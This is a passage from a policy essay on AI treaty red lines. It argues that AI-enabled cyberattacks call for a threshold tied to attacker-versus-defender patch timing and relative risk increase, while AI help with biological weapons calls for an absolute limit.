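The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* already treats weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks differently. Its weapons example would prohibit deploying the AI systems it covers, whereas its cyber example would prohibit only the "uncontrolled release" of systems able to disrupt critical infrastructure. A company could therefore still give a powerful hacking model to vetted defenders. The cyber example also covers models that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

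This is a moving comparison, but with defenders rather than with rival models. Let *A* be the number of days attackers need to build a working attack with the model, and *D* the number of days until most important systems have the fix. Attackers then have an opening of

max(0, *D* − *A*) days.

If *A* is 3 and *D* is 20, the opening is 17 days. If defenders use the same model to write and test fixes, and *D* falls to 8, the opening is 5 days. A treaty could require safeguards whenever the opening exceeded an agreed length. This requirement would apply even if another company's model were equally dangerous, but faster repairs would make it less strict.

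Negotiators would have to decide whose speed at installing software fixes counts. Phones may update within days, while a hospital may run old equipment for years, so an average would hide the people most at risk. The rule could instead use the slowest service on a list of essential services. States might exaggerate how quickly their services install fixes, though inspectors could check by scanning internet-connected machines for outdated software. Some systems will never get fixes, so the treaty would also need an absolute limit on models that can attack them without human help.

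*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives another reason to treat cyberattacks differently. It generally favors limiting the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. GovAI's page for the paper gives an example of such a limit, under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Researchers could estimate that increase from past attacks, and the baseline could be a fixed year rather than rival models.

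For biological weapons, an absolute limit fits better. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating software, and attacks are too rare for regulators to learn from them as they happen. Few people legitimately need help making a listed pathogen, and developers can give vetted virologists separate access. If vaccines and screening became much faster and more reliable, the Parties could raise the limit at a review conference.

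The two provisions would also start from different legal positions, because almost every state has renounced biological weapons, while many governments develop hacking tools and would resist a ban on possessing them. As a first step, MIRI suggests that the United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That promise would need no comparison baseline, but it would bind governments rather than criminals. A treaty would therefore still need a cyber threshold for the models that companies release.
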